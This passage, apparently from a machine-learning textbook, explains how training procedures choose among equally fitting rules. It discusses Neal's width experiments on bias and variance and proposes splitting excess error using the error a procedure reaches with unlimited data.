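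When several rules fit the training data equally well, the training procedure determines which one the learner returns. Gradient descent, for example, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. If it starts with zero weights on the dataset that records height in both metres and inches, every step changes the two weights in the ratio of the two columns, 1 to 39.37. The inches column therefore supplies 99.9% of the part of the final prediction that depends on height. If we first rescale both columns to the same spread, each supplies half. The class of linear rules is the same in both cases, but only the rule trained on rescaled columns keeps half of its height signal if the inches column later fails.

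Experiments on neural networks also show that the hypothesis class has a limited role in determining error. Neal trained networks of increasing width and measured the bias and variance of their predictions. In an influential 1992 paper, Stuart Geman and colleagues had claimed that reducing bias increases variance, but Neal found that both fell as the networks became wider. Part of the variance came from the random starting weights, and this part shrank steadily with width in networks that had more weights than they needed to fit the data. The rest came mostly from the choice of training sample. Neal also cites concurrent work in which test error follows the traditional pattern in small networks, then falls again after a sharp transition as the networks grow. A bound based on the VC dimension would lead one to expect larger networks to have higher error, because the VC dimension of many networks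 grows with the number of weights.

There are good reasons to give up the split here. The approximation error is near zero, so nearly all the excess error is estimation and optimisation error, and the division between those two depends on which of many minimisers we call ERM's choice. Redefining F as the set of functions that the training procedure can reach in practice would leave us without a fixed standard, because that set and its best member would change with the starting weights, the number of steps and the sample.

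The definitions still work, however, wherever the class is a real limit. If a regulator permits only threshold rules, F is the set of those rules, and it makes sense to ask how much that restriction raises the error. Pretraining a language model also differs from fitting a small dataset with a huge network, because there is too much text for the network to memorise most of it. Scaling laws for language models usually include a separate term that shrinks as the number of weights grows, much as an approximation error does.

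For a large network on a small dataset, a more useful middle point is the error that the same procedure would reach with unlimited data from the same source. The excess error then splits into the gap between the Bayes error and this limit, and the gap between the limit and the current predictor's error. We can estimate the limit roughly from a learning curve, without specifying which functions belong to F. We do have to specify how the network size and training length grow with the data, because a different plan gives a different limit. The new split also combines two causes that the old one separated. For the step search that ends at t = 2, the whole excess of 0.15 falls between the Bayes error and the procedure's limit, whereas the old split attributes 0.10 to the class and 0.05 to the search. The bank could remove the 0.05 by starting the search somewhere else.
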